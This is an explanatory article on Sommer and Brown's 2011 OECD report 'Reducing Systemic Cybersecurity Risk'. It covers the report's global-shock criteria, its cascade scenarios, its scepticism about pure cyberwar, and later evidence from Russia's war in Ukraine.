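# The OECD report "Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk" (Sommer and Brown, 2011)

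## What was the report, and what question did it set out to answer?

*Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk*, by Peter Sommer and Ian Brown, is a 121-page study of the worldwide harm that could come from failures of computers and networks and from attacks on them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, published it in January 2011. Sommer and Brown concluded that very few single cyber events could cause a "global shock" of the kind a pandemic or banking crisis can. They still expected computer failures to cause a good deal of local misery and loss, and they urged governments to prepare for it.

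### The project and the authors

The study came out of a larger project, Future Global Shocks, run by the OECD's International Futures Programme. The OECD dates the project to 2009, when the financial crisis was still fresh in people's minds and the programme began consulting its partners on how to follow up a decade of research into risk management. Over 18 months the programme gathered a background paper on anticipating extreme events and five case studies, on systemic financial risk, pandemics, cyber risk, geomagnetic storms and social unrest.

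Outside specialists wrote several of these papers. Harvey Rubin of the University of Pennsylvania wrote the one on pandemics, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Global action needed to tackle pandemics* (2011). CENTRA Technology, an American company, wrote *Geomagnetic Storms* (2011) on behalf of the US Department of Homeland Security. It covers disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that begin with eruptions on the Sun. The papers' subjects also overlapped. The OECD's *Social Unrest* uses cyber risk, pandemics and financial crises as three cases for studying the triggers and underlying causes of unrest.

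The programme asked two British academics to write the cyber study. Sommer belonged to the Information Systems and Innovation Group at the London School of Economics, and Brown to the Oxford Internet Institute at the University of Oxford. They discuss management, economics and law at length, and argue that purely technical answers to security problems are inadequate.

The report's title page is dated 14 January 2011, and a notice on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, *Reducing systemic cybersecurity risk* (Brown, 2011), announced its publication three days later. A disclaimer on the title page says that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member governments. "The OECD report" is therefore a convenient name, but the OECD did not adopt the study's conclusions by publishing it.

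### What counts as a global shock

Sommer and Brown asked how far cyber hazards could be as devastating as large pandemics and the 2007-10 banking crisis. To answer, they first had to say what made those events global.

In a pandemic, so many people fall ill at once that too few are left to staff hospitals, transport, the police, and the water, power and fuel supplies. This can set off a cascade, in which the failure of one system disables others that depend on it, until social order breaks down in several countries.

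The banking crisis spread through a longer chain of events. Many large financial institutions had made the same mistake of putting much of their money into debt instruments whose value depended on risky American mortgages. When the bubble burst, they could not meet their obligations. Loss of confidence in one institution led to loss of confidence in others, which spread the crisis across borders. The same institutions also financed the day-to-day cash flow of sound businesses, which laid off staff when that money dried up. The newly unemployed spent less, which hurt other firms. Share prices fell, and pension funds lost value.

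People with no connection to the original event suffered its consequences. Another feature of a global shock, according to Sommer and Brown, is that governments cannot deal with it alone and have to agree on and carry out a response together.

Sommer and Brown do not count the Haiti earthquake of January 2010 as a global shock because, they say, Haiti matters little to the world economy. They put floods in Pakistan and Bangladesh, and famine in parts of Africa, in the same class. Their test measures how far disruption spreads, not how much people suffer, so a cyber attack that crippled the hospitals of one small country for months could also fail it. An event can therefore be a catastrophe without being a global shock. Sommer and Brown also foresaw several plausible scenarios with serious effects on a single nation.

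Two other events of 2010 were borderline cases of a global shock. Ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull led to the cancellation of some 100,000 flights, stranded 7 million passengers and reportedly cost airlines more than USD 1 billion. Sommer and Brown thought the disruption might have become a global shock if the authorities had kept their initial, very large no-fly zones. They call the Gulf of Mexico oil spill marginal. It was a disaster for people in Louisiana and Florida, but it also affected British pensioners, many of whom did not know that their savings were partly invested in BP.

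"Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk" sets no numerical threshold for the test, such as a minimum number of deaths, dollars, days or countries. It gives only hints, such as the remark that losing Internet service, or even power and water, locally for a few days does not qualify. The range between that and a pandemic is very wide, and two careful readers could disagree about whether the same event qualifies.

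The project as a whole later adopted a slightly more precise definition. Marien's *OECD, Future Global Shocks*, a review of the project's final report, quotes it as "a rapid onset event with severely disruptive consequences covering at least two continents". This sets a geographic minimum, but a weak one, since any successful computer virus reaches two continents within days. The definition therefore depends mainly on "severely disruptive", which has no numerical threshold.

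CENTRA Technology applied much the same criteria to geomagnetic storms and concluded that an extreme storm could cause a global shock. Such a storm would affect several continents, repairing the damage to power transmission would take international cooperation, and a long blackout would hurt economies around the world.

That verdict also bears on the cyber study because Sommer and Brown use "cyber event" broadly, to include accidents and natural causes as well as attacks. Their few candidates for a single event that could qualify include a very large solar flare that destroyed satellites, mobile phone masts and switches, and a successful attack on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routing information for Internet traffic. Their conclusion that "few" events qualify therefore depends on both the wide range of causes they consider and the high threshold they set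 for the effect.

### Twenty years of alarm

By 2011, people had worried about a computer catastrophe for at least 20 years. Sommer and Brown say that Jim Bidzos of the security company RSA coined the phrase "Digital Pearl Harbor" in 1991, likening a cyber attack to Japan's surprise raid on the American fleet in 1941. Winn Schwartau's book *Information Warfare* followed in 1994, and investigators for the US Congress issued a report on security in cyberspace in 1996.

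Concern peaked again in 1998 and 1999 over Y2K, the fear that older computers, which stored years as two digits, would fail when the year 2000 began. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and industry spent USD 100 billion on preparations between 1995 and 2001, and the rest of the world probably spent at least as much. Yet Italy, Spain, Greece, Russia and Indonesia, which had prepared far less than the United States and Britain, had no significant failures.

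This does not prove that the money was wasted, because the less prepared countries may have had fewer old systems to go wrong, or may have received software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. Sommer and Brown report a consensus that much of the work was necessary, but they criticise how it was targeted. They cite a 2004 study of the British public sector by Quigley, in which more than half of the interviewees said their department had done no formal cost-benefit or risk analysis for its Y2K plans. IT departments had no reliable inventory of their own systems. The press ran headlines about aviation disasters and nuclear explosions, and hardly anyone involved questioned the assumptions behind them. But the threat was obvious and had a date, which persuaded organisations to pay for repairs they might otherwise have put off.

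Interest faded after 2000 and returned in 2007, when attackers hit government, banking and media websites in Estonia. They used distributed denial of service (DDoS), which means flooding a service with traffic from many computers until it stops responding. The computers form a botnet, a network of infected machines controlled by a remote operator, usually without their owners' knowledge. By 2010 investigators had found one botnet, Mariposa, with 12.7 million machines, and criminals could rent such computers for as little as four US cents each. Estonia suffered as much as it did mainly because it depended heavily on online services but had not invested in security to match.

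Similar attacks accompanied the fighting between Georgia and Russia in 2008. They were much larger at their peak than those on Estonia, but nobody could confidently tie them to a government. In the same year, almost certainly accidental damage to undersea cables cut off much of the Middle East and parts of South Asia. Reports of large-scale spying followed, much of it apparently from China, against companies such as Google and the office of the Dalai Lama.

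Stuxnet, malicious software apparently aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, appeared in 2010. It attacked SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) equipment, the computer systems that monitor and control services such as power grids and water supply. These systems once ran over private links, but newer ones use Internet protocols and sometimes the public Internet, which leaves them much more exposed. Stuxnet also relied on several zero-days, software flaws that attackers exploit before the maker or the security industry has a fix. The security company Symantec documented only 12 zero-days in 2009.

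Governments responded with new institutions and funding. NATO opened a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the Estonian capital, in 2008. Britain set up an Office of Cyber Security and an operations centre in late 2009, and its next government allotted £650 million in new funding. The first head of the US Cyber Command took up the post in May 2010. That year Richard Clarke, who had advised four American presidents, published *Cyber War* with Robert Knake, in which he wrote of "the age of cyber world war".

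Sommer and Brown wrote while governments were choosing between two broad approaches. Some were building up military capabilities because they believed that attack was the main danger and that they could deter it. Others were extending their civil emergency plans, which deal with floods and epidemics, to cover computer failures of any origin. Overestimating the threat from hostile states would make governments more likely to choose the military approach.

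### The trouble with the evidence

Alarming claims about cyber attacks were hard to check against the record, first because writers defined "attack" differently. If an analyst counts every virus that a scanner blocks, every suspicious probe of a network and every phishing email (a message meant to trick people into giving away their passwords), even a small and unimportant system is attacked several times an hour. Counting only cases that ended in a criminal conviction leaves almost no attacks. Sommer and Brown found that most writers used definitions somewhere between these extremes, which varied from one writer to the next. It was also debatable whether a bomb in a computer centre should count. Surveys did not solve the problem, because it was often doubtful that all respondents had used the same definition.

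Estimates of loss were no better. Cyber events seldom destroy anything physical, so the direct loss is often very low and the total depends on what the estimator adds to it. A company might add the cost of cleaning up, and perhaps the price of protective software it should have bought years earlier. An insurer might pay for lost revenue that last year's accounts can prove, but not for a contract the company thinks it would have won had its computers been working. Damage to reputation is even harder to price. Once an insurer has paid, most of the loss has moved from the victim to the insurer, so the total also depends on whose loss is counted. Few published estimates explained such assumptions. "Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk" itself repeats a figure of up to USD 400 million for the damage done by Melissa, an email virus of 1999, with no explanation of what it covers.

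Some of the best-known incidents may never have happened. In June 1996 the London *Sunday Times* reported that criminals had extorted GBP 400 million from financial firms in the City of London with radio-frequency guns, devices that would burn out computer chips from a distance. The story was firmly and repeatedly denied. Sommer and Brown add that even if all the victims had conspired to keep quiet, such weapons should have damaged other things nearby, such as traffic lights, and nobody ever produced evidence of that. Other incidents may go unreported because victims hide their losses to protect their reputations.

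The last difficulty was that computing changes too fast to build up the long runs of comparable data that let insurers price motor accidents. Microsoft's leading operating system grew from 4.5 million lines of code in 1993 to 40 million in 2001, and at one error per thousand lines the later version would contain 40,000 errors. By contrast, small changes to the Internet's basic design had taken a decade longer than expected. Sommer and Brown thought trends in hardware and population were easier to forecast than those in software and social habits, but they warned that past events might be a poor guide to future ones.

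That warning also applies to Sommer and Brown's own argument. Poor data cannot show whether a danger is large or small, and their later reassurance rests partly on how briefly past attacks lasted.

Because there was so little quantitative data, Sommer and Brown worked mainly by reasoning through cases. They start with fifty years of computing history and the growing dependence on networks. They then sort the hazards into accidents, deliberate attacks, overload and espionage, and give the main remedies for each. Next they present scenarios, with detailed tables in two appendices, one for cyber events on their own and one for cyber failures that coincide with another disaster. Finally, they review how well governments, companies and the law were prepared, then give their conclusions and recommendations.

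## Why did it find that very few single cyber events could cause a global shock?

A computer failure can become a global shock only by spreading, so Sommer and Brown first consider how one system brings down another. The simplest way is overload. Engineers design a system for its normal load, with some allowance for growth and unexpected demand. If a catastrophe pushes demand past those limits, the system stops working. Its load may then pass to a similar system and overload that as well, while other systems lose information they need to function. Even a fail-safe design can make things worse. A fail-safe machine shuts down in an orderly way when overloaded, but its traffic then moves to another machine, which may shut down for the same reason.

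How far a failure spreads also depends on the structure of the industry. Sommer and Brown take three structural features from Borg's 2005 article *Economically Complex Cyberattacks*: redundancy, where another system can do the same job; interdependence, where one business activity feeds into another; and near monopoly, where a few companies supply an essential product or service to a whole industry. They find that many critical infrastructure industries, which supply essentials such as power, water, communications and health care, have little redundancy and a good deal of interdependence and near monopoly. British food retailing has a similar structure. Four or five supermarket chains take nearly 80% of grocery spending, keep about four days' food on the shelves and rely on computers to reorder at the last moment.

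These features show where to look for trouble, but not how bad it will be. Borg complains that people in cybersecurity talk casually of "knock-on effects" with little understanding of how they work or how to measure them. Sommer and Brown also cite Hines and others, who found that many theoretical models of electricity networks are misleading.

Sommer and Brown separate inception risk, which is an organisation's exposure to hazards, from spread risk, which is the impact of an event once it has happened. A virus scanner may lower inception risk without reducing spread risk, which depends on how the organisation and its systems fit together. *Resilience* (2026) draws a related distinction between a shock from outside, such as an earthquake, and a cascade in which feedback amplifies the failure of a few parts. Sommer and Brown conclude that ranking cyber catastrophes by their triggers is a mistake.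 The same trigger can have very different results, so whether a DDoS attack is worse than a severed cable depends on what happens next.

Companies also have weak incentives to pay for security that protects other people. Van Eeten and Bauer (2008), in *Economics of Malware*, an OECD working paper on malicious software, note that many software markets reward the first company to release a product, so speed matters more than security. Much malware uses the computer it infects to attack others but does little harm to that computer, which helps it escape notice, so the owner has little reason to pay to remove it. But incentives can change, as they did for Internet service providers. In the late 1990s many providers said that virus protection was their customers' responsibility. A few years later viruses were overloading the providers' own networks, and most began to scan email because it cost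 less than adding capacity.

Sommer and Brown quote Van Eeten and Bauer's remark, from the same paper, that poor security decisions "may cascade through the whole system". The original continues "as positive or negative externalities", meaning benefits or costs that fall on people other than the decision-maker. Their argument helps explain why insecure computers are so common, but it does not show that one computer's failure will disable others.

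### The blackout of August 2003

Sommer and Brown's classic example of a cascade is the August 2003 power cut in the north-eastern United States and Canada. In their account, hot weather raised demand and a generating plant in Ohio went offline. This strained high-voltage lines, which touched overgrown trees. A computerised energy management system then developed a race condition, a software fault in which the result depends on the order in which operations finish, and this triggered an alarm. The load moved to a backup system, which also failed, and further failures followed over four hours. Other power plants went into safe mode, and more than 500 generating units became unavailable. The blackout affected 45 million people in eight American states and 10 million in Canada.

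The effects then spread beyond the power industry. Water supplies failed in places because the pumps had no electricity. Trains stopped running into and out of New York City and across much of the north-east. Mobile phone service suffered when backup generators ran out of fuel. Many factories closed, and crossing the border became difficult because electronic checks no longer worked. There were reports of looting in Ottawa and Brooklyn.

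The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), gives a different account of the computer failure. Alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working shortly after 14:14, so the operators received no alarms. At 14:41 the server running that software failed, and a backup computer took over its functions. The frozen alarm program was transferred too, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realized that the computers were not working properly, although the company's IT staff knew. The operators discounted warnings from outside because they were relying on out-of-date information.

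Power lines in north-east Ohio began to fail at 15:05, and the loss of one more at 16:05:57 set off a cascade. Within seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The computer failures kept operators from seeing the problem while there was still time to act, but the blackout spread from state to state through the grid itself. Protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault, responded to overloads as if they were faults and cut off one line after another. The North American Electric Reliability Council's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to a failed alarm processor or a tree. The blackout therefore looks more like a combination of a software failure and ordinary trouble on the grid than a single cyber event.

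The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the electrical disturbance in the 2003 blackout weakened with distance, and that high-voltage, densely connected networks to the south and west absorbed much of it. Once the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, the disturbance could not spread further. Within the affected area, most of New England kept its power because supply and demand there came back into balance. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from USD 4 billion to USD 10 billion, which made the blackout a severe regional disaster but well short of a global shock.

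### Twenty scenarios

In Appendix 1, Sommer and Brown work through 20 scenarios of this kind. For each, they consider what could trigger the event and how easily, its initial local effects and how long they would last, how the effects might spread, and what longer-term recovery would involve. They then rate the event's potential for global impact. Some scenarios don't specify whether the cause is an accident or an attack, because the effects matter more here than the motive.

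| Potential for global impact | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Yes, if successful | Compromise of the Internet's core infrastructure |
| Yes, if very large | Solar flare |
| Medium | Multi-pronged cyberwar attack on a country |
| Only as part of a nuclear explosion | Electromagnetic pulse (a burst of radiation that destroys computer chips) |
| Depends on the data stolen | Large-scale industrial espionage |
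| Low | Fundamental flaw in a popular operating system; failure of electricity supply; DDoS attack on essential utilities; zero-day malware; malware aimed at critical infrastructure; loss of banking data; loss of tax and benefits data |
| Low and short-term | Failure at a telecommunications company; loss of a critical cable, satellite link or switch |
| Short-term | Failure of transport control; physical damage to financial settlement systems |
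| No or none | DDoS attacks on a bank, on health care, or on tax and benefits services; loss of health data |

Sommer and Brown conclude that a compromise of the Internet's core infrastructure could cause a global shock, but only under demanding conditions. It would require a hard-to-fix weakness in a large share of the central routers and domain name servers (the computers that translate names into numerical addresses), a compromise of BGP, or both. Somebody would also need the means and motive to exploit it, and would probably suffer from the results too. If the attack worked, the web and email would stop, though people with enough technical skill and a reliable directory might still communicate using numerical addresses. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which exist for such events, would handle the repair, but the many parties that run the Internet might first have to agree on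 a remedy. Meanwhile, the damage could spread widely because governments and businesses depend on Internet services. If the problem were fixed quickly, Sommer and Brown expect some loss of confidence but otherwise a full recovery.

The electricity supply could fail for many more reasons: flood, fire, earthquake, a bomb, very hot or cold weather, poor maintenance, or a breakdown in the systems that manage the grid. Customers and any critical services without a generator would lose power, either locally or across a wider area. Sommer and Brown expect some supply to return within hours, and remote places to wait days but not much longer. The failure could disrupt water, oil, hospitals and food shops. It could also cascade through the grid if neighbouring plants became overloaded while making up the shortage. They nevertheless rate this event "low", and their evidence on recovery is that no outage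 of potential continental significance had lasted more than 24 hours.

That is wrong for some of the people affected by the 2003 blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which Sommer and Brown cite for their account of it, reports that parts of the United States had no power for four days and that parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. These longer disruptions weaken the reassurance, but they don't change the rating, because a few days without electricity in one region still falls short of a global shock.

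A large solar flare could also black out a grid, and it gets a "yes" as a possible global shock, mainly because of the physical damage it could do. The flare may peak for only a few hours, as did the 1989 magnetic storm that cut power to several million people in Quebec for nine hours. But a very large one could destroy equipment for which no spares are at hand, and replacing satellites might take months. How long the disruption lasts matters at least as much as how many people it affects on the first day.

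Several of the lower ratings describe the expected outcome and leave out the worst one. Sommer and Brown rate a failure of transport control "short-term", yet they say that flight cancellations and delays could go on for months if a major air traffic control centre were physically damaged and had no viable backup. They give the same rating to physical damage to the systems banks use to settle payments, because all the big systems have remote backup sites. If recovery were slow, however, investors might try to protect themselves in ways that cascaded like the banking crisis of 2008-10.

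The choice of scenario can also determine the rating. The "large-scale" DDoS attack on banking is a short attack on the Internet services of one bank, so its rating of "no" is unsurprising. Elsewhere in the report, Sommer and Brown imagine a worse version of the activist group Anonymous's 2010 attacks on Mastercard, Visa and PayPal, which had withdrawn payment services from WikiLeaks. If the attackers had continued and kept changing their methods, many businesses that depend on card payments might have failed, their staff would have lost their jobs, and their suppliers might have failed in turn. Sommer and Brown thought such an attack "might have 'gone global'", but they did not include it among the 20 scenarios.

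Sommer and Brown found few such events partly because their threshold, a global shock, was high. Bateman, in a later paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats national-scale damage as enough for systemic cyber risk. A long power cut or telecommunications failure might well meet that lower threshold.

### Why most events stay local

Sommer and Brown give nine reasons why cyber events tend to stop before they cascade. Engineers designed the Internet to send traffic around failed parts, and the main telephone networks can do the same, though a little more slowly. Many cyber events destroy nothing physical, so recovery means repairing software or data. In the past, remedies for new flaws and malware had appeared within a few days. Few single DDoS attacks had lasted more than a day, because defenders learn to recognise and block the hostile traffic and a long attack gives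 investigators more time to find the culprit.

Many government departments and large companies also have backups and contingency plans. When a bank or health-care provider fails, a rival can often take over some of its essential work. Malware scanners and firewalls are common enough that attackers must keep finding new methods. Many of the networks that carry the most important data, including data on world financial transactions, are not connected to the Internet and use specialised equipment, so an attacker would need inside knowledge.

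Sommer and Brown also cite Libicki's 2009 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Libicki argued that a larger attack gives engineers more of the data they need to diagnose a weakness and a stronger incentive to fix it.

These reasons make a good case against assuming that connected systems will all fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which considers how disruptions involving AI might grow into catastrophes, applies the same reasoning to infrastructure. It argues that a local problem becomes systemic when dependencies transmit it and the available barriers fail, and that interconnection alone does not show that this will happen.

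The reasons are not equally strong. The lack of physical damage is perhaps the most important, since solar flares and electromagnetic pulses, which destroy hardware, are among the few events that Sommer and Brown think could have global effects. But they also mention demonstrations in which commands sent to SCADA equipment destroyed it. Rerouting helps only while the alternative routes can carry the extra load. Sommer and Brown expect diverted Internet traffic to move more slowly, whereas in 2003 diverted electricity caused one line after another to disconnect. Tracing the culprit helps to end an event only if someone caused it deliberately.

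The claim that a rival can step in fits poorly with Sommer and Brown's finding that many critical industries have little redundancy. They also expected some fallbacks to disappear as governments moved public services online, closed local offices and shed staff. Britain's Cyber Security Operations Centre predicted that the move online would soon pass "the point of no return", because the savings came from cutting the people needed to go back to the old methods.

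### The "perfect storm"

Sommer and Brown limit this finding to single events, and they tell policymakers to worry about two cyber events happening at once or a cyber event striking during another disaster. Either could create what they call "perfect storm" conditions. In Appendix 2, they explore cyber failures during a pandemic, a banking crisis, and a very large physical disaster such as a flood or earthquake.

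In a pandemic, health authorities need communications to track the disease and send drugs where people need them. A telecommunications company might normally fix a failure in a few hours by reloading its old software, but with key staff ill the repair could take longer, and some patients might die. In four of the eight pandemic scenarios, the only global effect Sommer and Brown see is that health authorities around the world have to track the disease and perhaps help each other with drug supplies. They rate the global effect of two others as "none" and leave the remaining two unrated.

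After an earthquake or flood, the loss of telephones and the Internet could leave rescuers with little more than point-to-point radio. Recovery times become hard to predict because each failure delays the repair of the other. Yet nine of the ten scenarios for physical disasters get a "low" rating for global impact, and the tenth has no rating.

A banking crisis is the only case in which Sommer and Brown say that the global impact "could be high". Customers already fear for their savings and businesses for their cash flow, and being unable to contact a bank would add to the panic. This part of the appendix is also the least detailed. It has two entries, one for malware and one that groups together seven failures, from a power cut to the loss of banking data. It contains little about recovery beyond the observation that much will depend on the nature of the crisis.

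The appendix gives the "perfect storm" warning only modest support. A banking crisis like that of 2007-10 is already a global shock, and Sommer and Brown do not estimate how much worse a cyber failure would make it. An earthquake that is not already a global shock would be a better test of whether a cyber failure can turn a disaster into one, and the ratings for that case are low. The appendix also does not examine two unrelated cyber failures happening at the same time. The nearest case is the cyberwar attack in Appendix 1, which is rated "medium".

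The warning is more persuasive when one disaster causes the other, because two independent disasters will seldom coincide. A pandemic, for example, can overload the Internet. In a 2009 analysis that Sommer and Brown quote, the US Government Accountability Office expected pupils sent home from school to watch videos and play games online while their parents tried to work over the same residential networks. The extra traffic was likely to exceed those networks' capacity in metropolitan areas. Too much traffic can also bring down websites that give out emergency information, just when people most need them. Governments would have good reason to prepare for this even if it never caused a global shock.

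### Judgements without probabilities

None of the 40 entries in the two appendices gives a numerical probability, because long-run data are lacking. Sommer and Brown describe a rougher method that emergency planners use in such cases, which scores probability and impact separately as high, medium or low, but they did not apply it. As a result, it is often unclear whether "low" means that an event is unlikely to happen or that it would not spread if it did. The two "yes" ratings don't reflect likelihood, since both are for events assumed to have already succeeded or to be very large.

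Costs could be measured to some extent. *Costs to the U.S. Economy of Information Infrastructure Failures* (Dynes, Andrijcic and Johnson, 2006) estimated them using field studies and economic data. Sommer and Brown cite an estimate by de Bruijne and van Eeten that California's electricity crisis of 2000-01 cost society USD 60-70 billion, although blackouts occurred on only eight days, for 27 hours in all. Short disruptions can evidently be very expensive, and ratings based largely on duration may miss this.

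The reliance on past experience is harder to remedy. In April 2011, three months after the OECD report appeared, *Resilience of the Internet Interconnection Ecosystem*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, observed that technical problems in the connections between the networks that make up the Internet had caused a few hours of disruption but no long-term effects, and asked, "have we just been lucky?" The post introduced a study for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's summary of the study, *The Internet Interconnection ‘ecosystem’*, called the Internet "extremely resilient" so far but warned that it was vulnerable to simultaneous disruptions. A record of short outages is evidence that the defences work against the failures that have occurred, but it is much weaker evidence about a new kind of failure.

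Sommer and Brown anticipated much of this criticism. They say the scenarios in Appendix 1 are meant to help readers understand mechanisms and risk factors, and are neither precise forecasts nor an exhaustive list. They call those in Appendix 2 "indicative examples, not actual forecasts". These caveats and their warning about relying on past events are fair, but they apply equally to the report's main conclusion, which rests on the same two appendices. Sommer and Brown therefore limit that conclusion to "foreseeable" events and "present information", and say that the threats need frequent reassessment.

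## What did it conclude about cyberweapons and cyberwar, and what did it advise governments to do?

Sommer and Brown define a weapon as "directed force". Its users can control its release and forecast its effects reasonably well, and it does not harm them, their friends or innocent third parties. Because someone must be able to aim it, a weapon is harder to assess than most of the report's scenarios, which start from a system failure, whatever the cause.

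To judge a cyberweapon, Sommer and Brown ask how often it will succeed, what collateral damage it might do, and how much skill and inside knowledge it needs. They also ask whether the victim can detect it before or during use, how long its effects last, and how soon somebody will block the attack or identify the attacker.

Ordinary viruses fail the test because they infect any unprotected computer they reach, including those of the attacker's friends. Electromagnetic pulse devices also fail, since the builder has to store a large amount of energy, release it very quickly without destroying the device, and direct it away from friendly equipment. Even then, chips in a well-shielded cabinet may survive. A DDoS attack on a chosen target passes because one person with one computer can launch it through a botnet, at very little cost and with a good chance of staying hidden. Sommer and Brown compare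 a brief attack of this kind to a military exercise or an "accidental" intrusion into another country's territory.

The test is strict enough to exclude landmines, which often harm third parties but are still weapons. Sommer and Brown do not apply it consistently, since their summary lists viruses and worms among the cyberweapons already in widespread use. Cyberweapons can become ubiquitous much more easily under that looser definition.

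Stuxnet shows how much work a precise attack takes. An attacker targeting SCADA equipment must know a weakness in the particular hardware, have a tool that exploits it, locate each device, and work out how far the effects will spread. Symantec's analysis, which Sommer and Brown cite, identified at least four components in Stuxnet. One chose which industrial control systems to attack, and another infected the small computers that run the machinery. A third was the code placed on those computers, and the fourth was a rootkit, which hides malware on an infected Windows machine. Besides its zero-days, Stuxnet required a great deal of intelligence gathering.

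### Why a pure cyberwar is unlikely

Sommer and Brown judge a cyberwar by its scope, intensity and duration, as they would any other war. A pure cyberwar would have to meet these standards with cyberweapons alone. Espionage doesn't count as cyberwar, and neither does a short attack by hacktivists (activists who use hacking techniques).

Single DDoS attacks are short-lived, so a campaign on that scale would need a series of previously unseen attacks, each with its own botnet. To predict the result, the planners would have to know what each target system did and its network addresses, software, defences and backups.

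A successful cyberattack could also cause problems for the attacker. Economies depend so heavily on each other's networks that cascading failures might hurt the attacker and its allies, and an enemy that has lost its communications may be unable to surrender.

Sommer and Brown give more weight to a strategic reason. States fight over territory, resources, religion or old grievances, and once fighting, they have little reason to give up bombs and missiles. Libicki's RAND study similarly concluded that cyber operations could confuse an enemy's operators for a while, but only in support of other forces.

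Despite their scepticism, Sommer and Brown predicted that the use of cyberweapons would soon be ubiquitous. They expected cyberweapons to serve in nearly all future wars, and the skirmishes before them, as a "force multiplier", something that makes other weapons more effective. They cited a 2009 article by Wesley Clark and Peter Levin, which raised the possibility that hidden malware had switched off Syrian radar before an Israeli air raid in 2007.

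Clarke and Knake saw a greater danger. In *Cyber War*, they imagined a series of attacks on different targets, each magnifying the effects of the others. They complained that the United States had once deployed thousands of fighter aircraft and missiles to protect its people and industry from nuclear attack, but now told them to defend themselves against cyber attack. The argument against pure cyberwar only partly addresses their concern, because a state could bomb its enemy's airfields and also shut down its power grid by computer. That would not be a pure cyberwar, but the blackout would be just as serious. The appendix's "medium" rating for a multi-pronged cyber attack on one country allows for this danger.

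A year after the OECD report, Thomas Rid of King's College London went further in his article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". He argued that an act of war must be political, serve as a means to an end, and be at least potentially lethal, and that the side responsible must eventually be identifiable. No cyber attack had met all these conditions, and he did not expect one to.

His colleague Stone (2012), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, replied that breaking things can be an act of war even if nobody means to kill. Stone's example is the two American bombing raids on the German town of Schweinfurt in 1943, which were meant to stop the production of ball bearings. The raids killed 203 and 276 people on the ground, but the deaths were incidental to the aim. The example is awkward because Rid requires only that an act be potentially lethal, and bombing a town certainly is. Stone argues more persuasively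 that a state can commit an act of war in secret, and that technology can turn a small force, such as a few keystrokes, into great violence.

In his reply, *More Attacks, Less Violence*, Rid (2013) pointed out that computer code carries no explosive charge. To destroy anything, it has to misuse energy in the system it attacks, and it can't harm a human body directly. He added that cyber attacks let spies and saboteurs achieve their aims with less violence than before.

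Much of this dispute is about what the word "war" means. Stone argues that cyberwar is possible, while Sommer and Brown say only that a pure cyberwar is unlikely, so both could be right. Rid's point about energy is more relevant to Sommer and Brown's forecast, because it helps explain why code so rarely does the physical damage that makes recovery slow.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested these forecasts. Russia launched cyber attacks, but they did not black out the country. Many commentators had expected an attack that would do so at once, which the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) calls a "kill strike".

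About an hour before the ground invasion, hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, attacked the satellite network Viasat. According to Kott, Dubynskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security*, the hackers entered the network's management system and sent commands that overwrote the memory of thousands of modems, which then stopped working. The attack significantly disrupted the Ukrainian government's communications in the first weeks, but Kott and colleagues found no evidence of a tangible military benefit. Terminals for Starlink, another satellite service, began to arrive four days after the attack.

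Telecommunications companies recovered from other serious attacks. In March 2022 Ukrtelecom lost 87% of its network capability but restored full service within 15 hours. Kyivstar, another major provider, lost thousands of virtual servers in December 2023 but recovered within a week. Ukraine had hundreds of separate providers, which arranged for customers of a damaged network to switch to a rival. Before the invasion, the government had also passed a law that allowed critical data to move to servers abroad. Many critical industries lacked this kind of redundancy in 2011.

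Kott and colleagues, one of whom works at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, credit Ukraine's success mainly to resilience. They give examples of successful recoveries but do little to test other explanations, such as the theory that Russia held back its best weapons. Prevention clearly mattered too. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped malware that targeted electrical substations and could have cut off power to about two million people.

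Torres-Soriano (2026), in *The war that redefined cyber war*, compared cyber attacks with conventional strikes more systematically, using incidents reported by Ukraine's CERT and an assessment of the most significant operations. He found that even the most destructive cyber attacks had temporary, reversible and local effects, while conventional strikes on the same kinds of targets did permanent damage. Natalia Tkachuk, a senior Ukrainian security official, gave much the same explanation in The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* (2026): "Russia sees that missiles are a much easier way to destroy infrastructure". Her explanation supports the strategic argument against pure cyberwar.

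The evidence also suggests that preparation is important. According to a 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, Russia planned patiently early on but performed less well against defenders who responded in real time.

Cyberweapons have worked as force multipliers, but more by spying in support of attacks than by disrupting the enemy during them. Schulze and Kerttunen (2023), in *Cyber Operations in Russia's War against Ukraine*, found that combined operations were hard to carry out because cyber effects are uncertain, malware takes time to develop, and cyber and conventional operations move at different speeds. The version published by the German research institute SWP (2023) cites an earlier study of DDoS attacks and conventional operations in Syria and eastern Ukraine, which found that the timing was often off.

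The officials told The Record that by early 2026 Russian hackers inside Ukraine's energy networks were more interested in mapping facilities, following repair crews and assessing missile damage. AWS's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings* describes similar methods in the Middle East. In January 2024 hackers linked to Iran searched for a particular ship's location, and five days later Houthi forces fired a missile at it unsuccessfully. In June 2025 another Iranian group gained access to live cameras in Jerusalem six days before Iran launched missiles at the city. Timing alone doesn't prove a connection, but Israeli authorities also said that Iran was using hacked cameras to adjust its aim.

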